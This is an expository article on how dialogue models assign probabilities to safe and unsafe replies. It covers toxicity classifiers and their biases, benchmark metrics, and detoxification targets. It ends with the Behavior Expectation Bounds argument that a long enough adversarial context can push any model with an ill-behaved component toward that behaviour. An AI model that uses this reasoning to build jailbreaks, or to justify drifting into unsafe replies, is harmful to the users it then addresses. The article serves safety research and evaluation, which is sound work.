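# Safe and Unsafe Response Distributions in Dialogue Models

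## How a dialogue model assigns probabilities to responses

A dialogue model is a computer program that takes the text of a conversation and produces the next reply. General assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude contain one, as did the experimental chatbots that Microsoft and Facebook released around 2020. Its core is a large language model, a neural network that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict the next word. The network assigns a probability to every possible reply, including replies that are insulting, hateful or dangerous. Much research on chatbot safety aims to measure and reduce the total probability of such replies.

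### From tokens to whole responses

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its vocabulary is the list of all its tokens. *DialoGPT* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) describes a Microsoft chatbot of the same name with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A logit can be any number, positive or negative.

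A function with the name softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all. If uᵢ is the logit of token i, then

p(token i) = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", the words "all", "the", "your" and "that" have the logits 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. Softmax converts these to the probabilities 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, lowering one word's logit raises the probabilities of all the others, in proportion to their previous values. A word with a finite logit always has a probability above zero.

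To write a text, the program picks one token, adds it to the end and runs the network again on the longer text. In the textbook's example, once "all" is in place, "the" has a probability of 0.77. The probability of the two-word continuation "all the" is therefore 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. A whole response works the same way. If x is the conversation so far and y is a response of n tokens, then

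p(y|x) = p(y₁|x) × p(y₂|x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ|x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Zhang and colleagues use this product of token probabilities for DialoGPT, which treats a conversation as one long text with a special token at the end. The end token gives the model a probability of stopping at each point, and so a probability for each complete response. The response distribution is the set of these probabilities for a given conversation.

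A dialogue model that generates a response token by token also defines a probability distribution over whole responses. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that any probability distribution over texts implies a probability for each continuation of each opening. The two descriptions are equivalent, and researchers use whichever suits the problem.

### One distribution, one draw

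Suppose a user complains about a noisy neighbour, and suppose that only four replies are possible.

| Reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| "That sounds exhausting. Have you talked to them about it?" | 0.60 |
| "Your building may have rules about quiet hours." | 0.25 |
| "Stop whining, you idiot." | 0.10 |
| "No wonder they can't stand you, loser." | 0.05 |

The model assigns a probability to each of the four replies, but the user sees only one, usually chosen by sampling. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.60 produces the first reply, one between 0.60 and 0.85 the second, one between 0.85 and 0.95 the third, and anything higher the fourth. A real model samples one token at a time, but the probability of a particular response is still the product of its token probabilities.

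The two insults have a combined probability of 0.15. If only insults count as unsafe, this is the model's unsafe mass in this conversation. Kalai and colleagues similarly define a language model's error rate as the total probability it gives to a set of erroneous texts. Over 20 independent draws, the chance of getting no insults is 0.85²⁰, or about 4 per cent, but a user who asks only once will probably get a civil answer and may conclude that the model is polite.

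Decoding, the method of picking tokens, also affects what users see. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Jurafsky and Martin note that it produces generic and repetitive text, and that developers of large models prefer some form of sampling. One common form divides every logit by a number, called the temperature, before applying softmax. In their example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59 and lowers the probability of "that" from 0.08 to 0.02. If each of the four replies to the complaint were a single token, the same temperature would cut the share of insults from 15 per cent to about 3 per cent with no change to the network. Real replies have many tokens, so the effect on them is harder to predict, but any measured rate of insults still depends on the decoding settings as well as the model.

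A real model has far more possible replies than the four in the toy example. DialoGPT's vocabulary allows about 10⁹⁴ different strings of 20 tokens. Nearly all are gibberish with negligible probability, but many are sensible. Zhang and colleagues give four human replies that would all suit a caller who wants to report a break-in, and they argue that conversation leaves more room for different good answers than translation does. Because nobody can list a real model's whole response distribution and remove the bad entries, researchers have to estimate it from samples, or change it indirectly through the token probabilities, the training or the network's internal computation.

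### How training sets the probabilities

Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers it uses to compute the logits. The first and largest stage, pretraining, produces a base model. The network receives text, mostly from the web, and at each position the training program checks the probability the network gave to the token that came next. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of that probability. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.82 if the network gave the right token a probability of 0.44, and 2.53 if it gave it only 0.08. The program then changes the weights slightly to reduce the average loss.

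This loss does not reward courtesy, so when the next text in the data is an angry comment, training makes such a comment more probable. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this objective, predicting the next token of a web page, with the developers' objective for an assistant, following instructions helpfully and safely.

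The chatbots of 2019 and 2020 were trained with something close to the first objective. Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft built DialoGPT by further training OpenAI's language model GPT-2 on 147 million exchanges from Reddit. They removed replies that matched a long blocklist of offensive phrases and excluded many forums likely to contain offensive content. The model still sometimes produced toxic replies, which they gave as their reason for not releasing the code that generates text.

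To train BlenderBot, Facebook's AI laboratory added a stage of fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of texts. In *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020) first trained the model on 1.5 billion Reddit comments, then fine-tuned it on conversations between paid crowdworkers who were told not to use toxic or biased language. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave the smallest version of the model openings from Reddit and from ConvAI2, one of the crowdworker datasets, and ran a safety classifier (a program that labels text as safe or unsafe) on its replies. The share of replies flagged as unsafe fell from 17.8 to 9.5 per cent for Reddit openings and from 12.1 to 1.6 per cent for ConvAI2 openings.

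Fine-tuning thus made unsafe replies less likely without eliminating them, and the same model gave unsafe replies much more often when the preceding conversation was unsafe. Roller and colleagues mention that such models tend to copy the conversation they are in. The percentages depend on a classifier that makes mistakes, and the model has only 90 million parameters (trainable numbers), which is tiny by present standards, so the results are better evidence for the direction of the change than for its size.

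Training on human preferences came next. OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022 started from the base model GPT-3 and went through three steps:

1. Contractors wrote examples of good responses, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them.
2. Contractors ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and the team trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which output people would prefer.
3. Reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward, adjusted the language model so that its outputs scored higher with the reward model.

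When the prompt asked for a respectful answer, InstructGPT produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues call this a small improvement. They also found that the third step lowered performance on several public language tests, an effect they call an "alignment tax". Mixing some ordinary pretraining into the third step removed much of the loss.

Present-day assistants still get their initial probabilities from web text, but developers now adjust them much more before a user sees a reply than they did in 2019. In the August 2026 draft of their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin list pretraining, instruction tuning (fine-tuning on instructions and good responses) and preference training, followed by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports more than 10 trillion tokens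 of text, thousands of times the size of DialoGPT's Reddit collection. The sources include Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and preference data for reinforcement learning. For the newer Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic (2026) reports data filtering and "substantial post-training" after pretraining.

### Vectors inside the network

The network turns the incoming text into vectors (lists of numbers) and computes with them to produce the logits. Some methods of detoxification (lowering the toxicity of a model's output) work on these vectors directly. Describing these methods requires four more terms.

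The network computes in successive stages called layers. At each layer, it represents the text so far as a vector called a hidden state. The smallest DialoGPT has 12 layers, and each hidden state has 768 numbers. The network computes the logits for the next token from the hidden state at the last layer.

A direction is a vector in the space of hidden states along which some property varies. A researcher can look for a toxicity direction by averaging the hidden states of many insulting texts and of many civil texts, then subtracting one average from the other. The researcher then needs a separate test to check whether the result tracks toxicity or only something that tends to accompany it, such as swearing.

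A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on hidden states to find out what information those states contain. It typically computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state and converts the sum into a probability, such as the probability that the text is toxic. An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use that information to compute the next token.

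Steering adds a direction to the model's hidden states, or removes it, during generation. If h is the hidden state and v the direction, the program replaces h with h + αv, where α sets the strength and a negative α reverses the direction. The weights stay the same, but all later computation uses the altered hidden state, which changes the response distribution.

### Comparing two distributions

Any attempt to make a model safer replaces one response distribution with another, and researchers need to know how far apart the two are. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the average extra surprise for someone who expects distribution Q when the responses really come from distribution P:

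KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) × log₂( P(y) / Q(y) )

The sum runs over all responses y. The value is zero when the distributions are the same. It generally changes when P and Q trade places, and it is infinite if P gives some probability to a response that Q rules out. The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids both difficulties by comparing each distribution with the average of the two, M = ½(P + Q):

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

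The Jensen–Shannon divergence is symmetric, and with base-2 logarithms it lies between 0 and 1. Khalatbari, Bang and colleagues (2023) chose it for these reasons in *Learn What NOT to Learn*, where they trained a chatbot to move towards a safe distribution and away from a toxic one.

In the noisy neighbour example, if a second model gives probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30 to the two civil replies and zero to the insults, the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original model to the second is infinite, while the divergence in the other direction is 0.23. But the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.08 in both directions. If a third model gives 0.70 and 0.30 to the two insults and zero to the civil replies, its Jensen-Shannon divergence from the original is 0.68. The original model is much closer to the civil model because 85 per cent of its replies are civil.

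Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. A perplexity of 12 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if choosing among 12 equally likely ones. Roller and colleagues measured perplexities of 13.3 for the middle-sized BlenderBot and 12.2 for the largest on Reddit comments held out of training. Perplexities are comparable only between models with the same vocabulary. Researchers also use a language model to compute the perplexity of a chatbot's replies, and treat a low value as a sign of fluency. This is a rough guide, since dull replies, repetitive replies and well-formed insults can all have low perplexity.

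Khalatbari and colleagues want detoxification with these tools to make the output far less toxic than the original model's while keeping perplexity about the same. They also want the replies to remain relevant, varied and engaging, which perplexity does not measure. In the example, success would mean bringing the probabilities of the two unsafe replies, 0.10 and 0.05, close to zero while the two civil replies stay in the same proportion to each other. This is trivial with four replies in a table, but with 10⁹⁴ strings and no table, it depends on whether the unsafe responses have something in common that a classifier, a second model or a direction in the hidden states can pick out, and whether developers can then make those responses less likely without damaging the rest of the distribution.

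## What counts as an unsafe response and how toxicity is scored

In the noisy neighbour example, the unsafe mass was easy to add up because two of the four replies were plain insults. For a real chatbot, researchers need a rule for which responses count as unsafe, and they usually need a classifier to apply it because there are too many responses for people to read. Different rules and classifiers can give very different values for the unsafe mass of the same chatbot.

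### Toxicity according to the main classifiers

For most of the past decade, researchers measured toxicity with Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw opened in 2017. It takes a short text and returns a toxicity score between 0 and 1, along with scores for attributes such as threat, insult and profanity. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make people leave the conversation. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that the annotators who labelled the training comments could mark a comment as toxic if it met only one of these two conditions. It is also doubtful that toxic comments drive people away. In one experiment they cite, users spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds.

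Detoxify is an open-source classifier trained on comments from three public competitions that Jigsaw organised, so its definition of toxicity is much the same as Jigsaw's. Its documentation warns that it scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author".

The safety classifier in ParlAI, Facebook's software for dialogue research, applies a broader test, flagging any message that would be "not OK" in a friendly chat with a new online acquaintance. Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021) found in *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* that the classifier flagged a BlenderBot reply about preferring whiskey to wine. The reply isn't toxic, but it could be unsuitable if the user is a child.

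### Three ways for a chatbot to be unsafe

Toxicity covers only some of the responses that can hurt someone. Dinan and colleagues describe three kinds of failure.

- **Instigating.** The chatbot produces harmful content itself, as Microsoft's Tay did before the company withdrew it in March 2016. What counts as harmful can depend on the audience. A chatbot called Alana once read out a news article announcing that Santa Claus was "definitely dead".
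- **Agreeing.** The chatbot endorses a harmful statement by the user, or otherwise responds badly to it. Dinan and colleagues name this the ELIZA effect, after an early program that turned users' own words back on them.
- **Posing as an authority.** The chatbot gives bad advice on a medical problem, self-harm or an emergency. In one recorded test, a person taking the opioid OxyContin asked Siri how many drinks they could have that evening. Siri set an alarm for 10 p.m., and the person concluded that drinking was fine until then. The researchers who ran the test rated the potential harm as death.

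The Siri reply contains no rude words, so a toxicity classifier would be unlikely to flag it. Biased replies can also be polite. Dinan and colleagues count reinforcing negative stereotypes as a long-term harm, whether or not the chatbot insults anyone.

### The same words in different conversations

"I agree with you!" is a friendly reply to a remark about the weather and an unsafe one to a call for violence. The unsafe set therefore depends on the conversation. If U(x) is the set of responses that are unsafe after conversation x, then

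unsafe mass in x = Σ p(y|x), summed over all y in U(x)

Perspective, by contrast, scores a response without the conversation around it. If every response scoring at least 0.5 counts as unsafe, the set of unsafe responses is the same for every conversation. That set includes some harmless responses and leaves out some harmful ones, as in the cases below. The scores in these cases are guesses based on the known errors of such classifiers, not measurements.

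| Situation | Reply | Likely score of the reply alone | In the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user makes a hateful remark about immigrants | "Exactly." | Low | Unsafe |
| The user asks why a certain word is offensive | An explanation that quotes the slur | High | Safe |
| The user wants a banner with a slur that their own group has reclaimed | The banner text | High | Usually safe |
| The user asks whether to hire people of a certain nationality | "They are charming, but I would not give them any responsibility." | Low | Unsafe |
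| The user asks for help with an eviction notice | "Shall we talk about something else?" | Low | Safe in wording, but useless |

In *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) studied replies like "Exactly", which can be offensive or safe depending on what they agree with. They added replies from DialoGPT and GPT-3 to 2,000 Reddit threads. Crowdworkers then labelled each comment as offensive or safe and recorded whether it agreed with earlier comments. Most of the offensive chatbot replies were themselves insults, but a considerable number were offensive only because they agreed with an offensive comment.

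Baheti and colleagues compared a classifier that reads the whole thread, which should help it catch such replies, with one that reads each comment alone. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of offensive comments a classifier finds with the share of the comments it flags that are offensive. On replies, the whole-thread classifier scored 0.67 and the other 0.61. On the first comment of each thread, where there is nothing earlier to read, the gap was wider, at 0.74 to 0.60. The whole-thread classifier was built on DialoGPT, whose training on Reddit conversations probably explains much of the advantage.

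Slurs that a chatbot quotes or repeats are also hard to score. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective flags too many reclaimed slurs and labels counterspeech, which answers hateful remarks, as hateful. Even a person may find a chatbot's use of a reclaimed slur hard to judge, because reclaiming depends on the speaker's group and a chatbot belongs to none. The judgment also depends on how the word is used, since writing it for a banner at the user's request is different from greeting the user with it.

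Evasive replies are a problem for evaluation as a whole because a chatbot that always changes the subject gets a near-perfect toxicity score. Khalatbari and colleagues object that off-topic stock sentences defeat the purpose of a chatbot, which is to hold a natural conversation. Stock replies are useful in emergencies, for which Dinan and colleagues recommend text written by experts, such as the number of the emergency services. A response can also be inappropriate without agreeing with an offensive statement. For example, "I'm not sure what you mean by that" neither affirms nor objects to a hateful remark. Three members of Dinan's team annotated 75 responses to offensive statements and mostly agreed on which ones affirmed the statement, but all three found affirmation a poor guide to whether the response was appropriate.

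### RealToxicityPrompts and its measures

The most influential toxicity benchmark tests how language models continue a text. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, took 100,000 sentences from web pages linked on Reddit, with 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's toxicity scale, and cut each sentence in half. The first half serves as the prompt. About 22,000 prompts have a score of 0.5 or more and count as toxic. For each prompt, the model writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens, and Perspective scores them. The benchmark summarises the scores in two ways:

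- **Expected maximum toxicity** is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over all prompts.
- **Toxicity probability** is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more.

Gehman and colleagues obtained these results for three base models from OpenAI:

| Model | Expected maximum, toxic prompts | Expected maximum, other prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, other prompts |
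|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| GPT-3 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.50 |

GPT-3's toxicity probability of 0.50 is the chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt is toxic, not the share of all continuations that are toxic. If all prompts were equally risky, a 2.7 per cent chance of toxicity per continuation would be enough to produce this score, because the chance that all 25 are clean would be 0.973²⁵, or about 50 per cent. The score would also be 0.50 if half the prompts always led to toxic text and the other half never did, but then half of all continuations would be toxic. The score alone is compatible with both cases and with everything between them.

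Both measures also rise with the number of samples. Without any prompt, GPT-2 has an expected maximum toxicity of 0.44 over 25 samples and 0.65 over 100. Gehman and colleagues drew only 10 samples per prompt for one slow detoxification method. At 10 samples, the 4 per cent chance gives a toxicity probability of 34 per cent, compared with 64 per cent at 25, so results from different sample sizes can't be compared without a correction. A third measure, the toxic fraction, is the share of all continuations that the classifier flags. It estimates the average probability that a continuation is flagged and does not grow with the number of samples, but it is less informative about the worst case.

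Researchers also disagree about what the scores mean. Gehman and colleagues read a Perspective score as the probability that a text is toxic, because Jigsaw calibrates its scores. Hartmann and colleagues reply that Jigsaw does so on a collection in which half the texts are toxic. The score is a probability only for a population with the same share of toxic texts. Suppose the calibration is perfect, so that a score of 0.9 in Jigsaw's collection means odds of 9 to 1 that a text is toxic. If only 1 in 100 of a chatbot's replies is toxic, and its toxic and harmless replies are scored like the toxic and harmless texts in Jigsaw's collection, the odds that a reply scoring 0.9 is toxic are 9 to 99, a probability of about 8 per cent.

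### Errors, drift and disagreement

Gehman and colleagues checked Perspective against their own judgement on 100 web documents and 100 texts by GPT-2. They agreed with it on 88 per cent of the web documents but only 80 per cent of the GPT-2 texts, which suggests that Perspective is less reliable on the kind of text it scores in the benchmark.

Dinan and colleagues ran a harder test with 500 messages, many of them from conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot. They compared a list of offensive words, Perspective and the ParlAI classifier. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

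| Tool | Unsafe messages found, out of 217 | Safe messages flagged, out of 283 |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | 15 | 1 |
| Perspective | 75 | 16 |
| ParlAI safety classifier | 107 | 45 |

The best of the three missed half the unsafe messages. The gap between Perspective and the ParlAI classifier is partly due to their different definitions, since this test's labels cover safety and not only toxicity.

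Some scoring errors affect particular groups more than others. In Jigsaw's early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues cite studies in which Perspective flagged African American English too often, as academic classifiers also do. In another study they cite, an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97. Classifiers also tend to miss implicit hate, which relies on background knowledge instead of rude words. *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety evaluation, describes a similar pattern in work on ToxiGen, a dataset of statements about minority groups, where detectors flag the mere mention of a minority but overlook subtle hate. These errors probably occur because classifiers rely on surface features such as identity terms and dialect. But Jigsaw did not document who its annotators were or how they worked, so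 outsiders cannot trace a particular bias to its source.

The scores also changed over time. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without numbering the versions, and it did not announce every update. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the RealToxicityPrompts prompts in February 2023. The number scored as toxic had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46 per cent (the paper gives 49). They also rescored the outputs of 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark from Stanford that was then about six months old. One OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd in the ranking by toxic fraction, although its outputs were the same. A newer model can therefore look safer than an older one only because it was scored with a later version of Perspective. Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to rescore all the texts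 in a comparison at the same time.

People disagree about toxicity too. Researchers usually measure agreement between annotators with a coefficient such as kappa or alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Five crowdworkers labelled each thread for Baheti and colleagues. Pairs of workers gave the same answer on offensiveness 83 per cent of the time, but alpha was only 0.42, because most comments are inoffensive and two people who almost always say so will often agree by chance. On whether a comment agreed with earlier ones, alpha was 0.22. Baheti and colleagues counted a comment as offensive if at least two of the five workers did, so a minority could decide the label. These labels matched a careful annotator's well on a sample of 40 threads, but a stricter rule would have produced a smaller offensive set from the same answers.

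### What evaluators use now

Jigsaw will run Perspective until 31 December 2026 and will accept no new usage requests after February of that year, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. After the shutdown, nobody will be able to check an old score or score a new model on the same scale. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets as a fixed record.

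Two papers from January 2026, *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) and *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026), still score model outputs with Perspective, the first with the usual threshold of 0.5. Other researchers have moved to guard models, which are language models trained to classify prompts and responses. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) compares several of them. Meta's Llama Guard 3 labels a text as safe or unsafe and identifies the category of harm, while WildGuard also detects whether a response is a refusal. With Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, the evaluator can write the safety policy into the prompt. The policy can then cover bad medical advice as well as insults, but teams with different policies will measure different things under the same name.

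A third option is to give a general-purpose language model a definition of toxicity and ask it to judge each text. *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025), a study of posts on immigration, used this method because Perspective estimates how likely a text is to be toxic, not how severe the toxicity is. Ratings from two small models correlated with human ratings at 0.77 and 0.72. Chinese was the only one of the nine languages in *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (2025) in which a dedicated toxicity classifier matched human judgement better than all the language models did.

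The choice of judge still matters a lot. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, gave eight language models Perspective's definition of toxicity and the same additional rules, then asked them to label 766 Reddit posts. Three experienced annotators had labelled 112 of the posts (15 per cent) toxic after settling their disagreements. Their initial kappa was 0.69 on the more heated communities in the sample. GLM-4-32B found 38 per cent of the toxic posts. GPT-5-mini found 98 per cent, but half the posts it flagged were not toxic by the annotators' labels. From these figures, the estimated share of toxic posts would be about 8 per cent with GLM-4-32B and about 29 per cent with GPT-5-mini. It would be about 16 per cent with GPT-5.4-mini, which agreed best with the annotators.

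On a narrow question, a good language model judge can agree with people almost as well as people agree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), people and a language model judged whether each of 90 responses broke a specified rule. Kappa was 0.71 between the model and the people and 0.76 between pairs of people. Judges can agree less when responses are ambiguous. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports perfect agreement between two language models on two benchmarks with mostly clear-cut responses, and lower agreement on two others where a response often mixes refusal with compliance. Even perfect agreement doesn't show that the judgments are correct, because both judges can be wrong about the same response.

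Small differences in toxicity scores between well-behaved models may have nothing to do with harm. *TriEval* (2026) used a language model to rate four chatbots from 0 (harmless) to 1 (extremely toxic) and obtained averages between 0.05 and 0.085. All four refused every harmful request, but the models that discussed the request before declining it scored slightly higher.

Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible. Otherwise, they suggest classifiers with public weights and a fixed version, and they ask anyone who uses a language model as a judge to publish its settings and instructions.

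### From scores to the response distribution

Scored samples give an estimate of flagged mass, the total probability of the responses that a particular classifier flags. The estimate is weak when there are few samples. If a classifier flags none of 25 replies to a conversation, the flagged mass could still be as high as 11 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, because 0.887²⁵ is about 0.05. Lowering that limit to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 replies with no flags, and no number of unflagged replies can establish that the mass is zero.

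Getting from flagged mass to unsafe mass requires the classifier's error rates. If m is the unsafe mass, r the share of unsafe responses that the classifier catches and f the share of safe responses that it flags by mistake, then

flagged mass = r × m + f × (1 − m)

In the test with 500 messages, Perspective had an r of 0.35 and an f of 0.057. At these rates, a perfectly safe chatbot would have a flagged mass of 5.7 per cent, and one with an unsafe mass of 4 per cent would have a flagged mass of 6.8 per cent. Error rates are lower on ordinary conversation, where Perspective flagged only 1 of 180 replies by the larger BlenderBot to friendly openings. Because error rates from one kind of text don't apply to another, researchers need people to check a sample of the responses they want to measure.

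Comparisons between models are more reliable than absolute figures. If researchers use the same conversations, decoding settings and classifier version for two models, a large difference in scores is good evidence that one produces less of what the classifier recognises. It is weaker evidence about unsafe mass, because detoxification can change the kind of unsafe response as well as the amount, and r changes with the kind. Hartmann and colleagues describe another risk, which arises when Perspective is used both to label the training data for a detoxification method and to grade the result. A model that has learned Perspective's mistakes will then score well because of them.

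A dialogue model can give unsafe replies that contain few offensive words, as DialoGPT does. Its training data had been filtered with a blocklist, and Baheti and colleagues found profanity in only 6 of its 179 offensive replies, compared with two-thirds of the offensive comments by Reddit users. When Dinan and colleagues gave it 180 unsafe messages, the word list flagged 0.6 per cent of its replies, Perspective flagged 18 per cent and the ParlAI classifier flagged 42 per cent.

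## Safe and unsafe parts of the response distribution

Once the unsafe set is fixed, a chatbot's unsafe mass is the probability that its response falls in that set, though classifier errors make this probability hard to measure. Fixing the set also divides any model's response distribution exactly into a safe part and an unsafe part. Some researchers further assume that a language model behaves like a blend of a well-behaved writer and an ill-behaved one, and that a hostile conversation brings out the ill-behaved writer. This stronger assumption needs evidence.

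### The exact split

As before, U(x) is the set of responses that are unsafe after conversation x, and u is the total probability of that set. Conditioning on safety means discarding every unsafe response and scaling up the rest until the probabilities add up to 1 again. Conditioning on the unsafe set works the same way with the roles exchanged:

p_safe(y|x) = p(y|x) / (1 − u) for responses outside U(x), and 0 for all others

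p_unsafe(y|x) = p(y|x) / u for responses in U(x), and 0 for all others

The model's own distribution is a weighted average of these two:

p(y|x) = u × p_unsafe(y|x) + (1 − u) × p_safe(y|x)

This follows from the law of total probability, by which the probability of any event is the average of its probabilities in a set of mutually exclusive cases, weighted by how likely each case is. In the noisy neighbour example, u is 0.15, and the split looks like this:

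| Reply | p | p_safe | p_unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| "That sounds exhausting. Have you talked to them about it?" | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0 |
| "Your building may have rules about quiet hours." | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0 |
| "Stop whining, you idiot." | 0.10 | 0 | 0.67 |
| "No wonder they can't stand you, loser." | 0.05 | 0 | 0.33 |

Any set of responses splits the distribution this way. Only one of the four replies contains a question mark, so the distribution can also be written as 0.60 times a "questioning" distribution plus 0.40 times a "non-questioning" one. The existence of p_unsafe therefore doesn't show that the network has a separate mechanism for producing insults.

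The split is still useful because it gives detoxification a precise target, the safe distribution that changes the model least. Many distributions avoid the two insults, including that of a chatbot that always gives the first reply. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) shows that, among all distributions that always meet a yes-or-no requirement, the original distribution conditioned on that requirement has the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original. For safety, this is p_safe, and its divergence is log₂(1/(1 − u)), or 0.234 in the example. The chatbot that always gives the first reply has a divergence of 0.737, which is 0.503 higher because it also loses the good reply about quiet hours.

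Khalifa and colleagues also allow softer requirements, such as having half of all texts mention a female character. If the requirement is to reduce the unsafe mass from 0.15 to 0.01, the smallest change alters only the weights of p_safe and p_unsafe. The four probabilities become 0.699, 0.291, 0.007 and 0.003.

A language model has to choose its first token before anyone can check whether the finished response is safe, so a formula for the target distribution isn't enough to make a chatbot follow it. Khalifa and colleagues therefore trained a second language model to approximate their target distribution.

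### A mixture of sources

The exact split puts each response entirely on one side, but the same person can write both safe and unsafe text. Someone who posts abuse on a forum also posts ordinary advice about quiet hours, and a polite person sometimes loses their temper. A latent mixture allows for this overlap. It assumes that each text comes from one of several sources, that every source can produce every kind of text with some probability, and that the source is latent, meaning the reader never observes it directly.

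With two sources, let P₋ be the ill-behaved one, P₊ the well-behaved one, and w the prior weight of P₋, meaning its share before any conversation has taken place. The probability of a whole text is

P(text) = w × P₋(text) + (1 − w) × P₊(text)

After conversation x, the weight of the ill-behaved source depends on how well each source explains that conversation:

w(x) = w × P₋(x) / [w × P₋(x) + (1 − w) × P₊(x)]

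This is Bayes' rule. It is easier to apply with odds, because each new sentence multiplies the odds in favour of P₋ by the ratio of that sentence's probabilities under the two sources. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) describes prediction in such a model as inferring the hidden variable from the text so far, then averaging the next-token predictions under each of its possible values.

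Suppose that w is 1 per cent and that each sentence of a conversation is five times as likely under the ill-behaved source as under the well-behaved one. The odds of the ill-behaved source start at 1 to 99 and rise to 5 to 99, 25 to 99 and 125 to 99 after one, two and three sentences. Suppose also that the ill-behaved source gives an unsafe reply 60 per cent of the time and the well-behaved source 1 per cent of the time, whatever the conversation. The unsafe mass is then the average of these two rates, with weights w(x) and 1 − w(x).

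| Sentences so far | Weight of the ill-behaved source | Unsafe mass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 5% | 3.8% |
| 2 | 20% | 13% |
| 3 | 56% | 34% |

Civil sentences instead reduce the weight of the ill-behaved source. If the first sentence is five times as likely under the well-behaved source as under the ill-behaved one, that weight falls from 1 to 0.2 per cent.

The exact split gives a separate value of u for each conversation, and no value in one conversation rules out any value in another, so it has no comparable table. The mixture uses the same two sources everywhere, so it makes a prediction, which could be wrong, about how the unsafe mass will change as a conversation goes on. BlenderBot tends to give more unsafe replies after unsafe openings, which is consistent with that prediction but also with a simpler explanation, that the network copies the words and tone of recent text.

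The best-known source of this idea is work on in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt without changing its weights. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) shows that this ability arises when the training text comes from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are simple random text generators. The model infers which generator is producing the prompt and continues the text accordingly. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) notes that this result depends on technical assumptions and is not a theorem about arbitrary natural-language prompts.

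### Behavior Expectation Bounds

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, apply the mixture to safety. Their framework, Behavior Expectation Bounds, has three premises:

1. **Behaviour score.** Every sentence has a true score between −1 and +1 for a behaviour such as politeness. The score of a distribution is the average score of the sentences it produces.
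2. **Mixture.** The model's probabilities for whole texts are a weighted average of an ill-behaved component, with a weight above zero, and a well-behaved one. After any context whatever, the average score of the ill-behaved component stays at or below some negative number γ.
3. **Distinguishability.** However much text from the ill-behaved component has gone before, its next sentence is still evidence for that component. The average strength of this evidence, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two components, always exceeds a fixed amount β.

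Given these premises, Wolf and colleagues prove that some context exists after which the whole model's average score falls to γ or arbitrarily close to it. This happens because evidence multiplies the odds, as in the previous table, and odds that start above zero will pass any level if enough evidence accumulates. A small prior weight offers limited protection because the required length grows only with the logarithm of 1/w. In the example with five-to-one sentences, cutting the prior weight from 1 to 0.01 per cent raises the number of sentences needed to pass one half from three to six.

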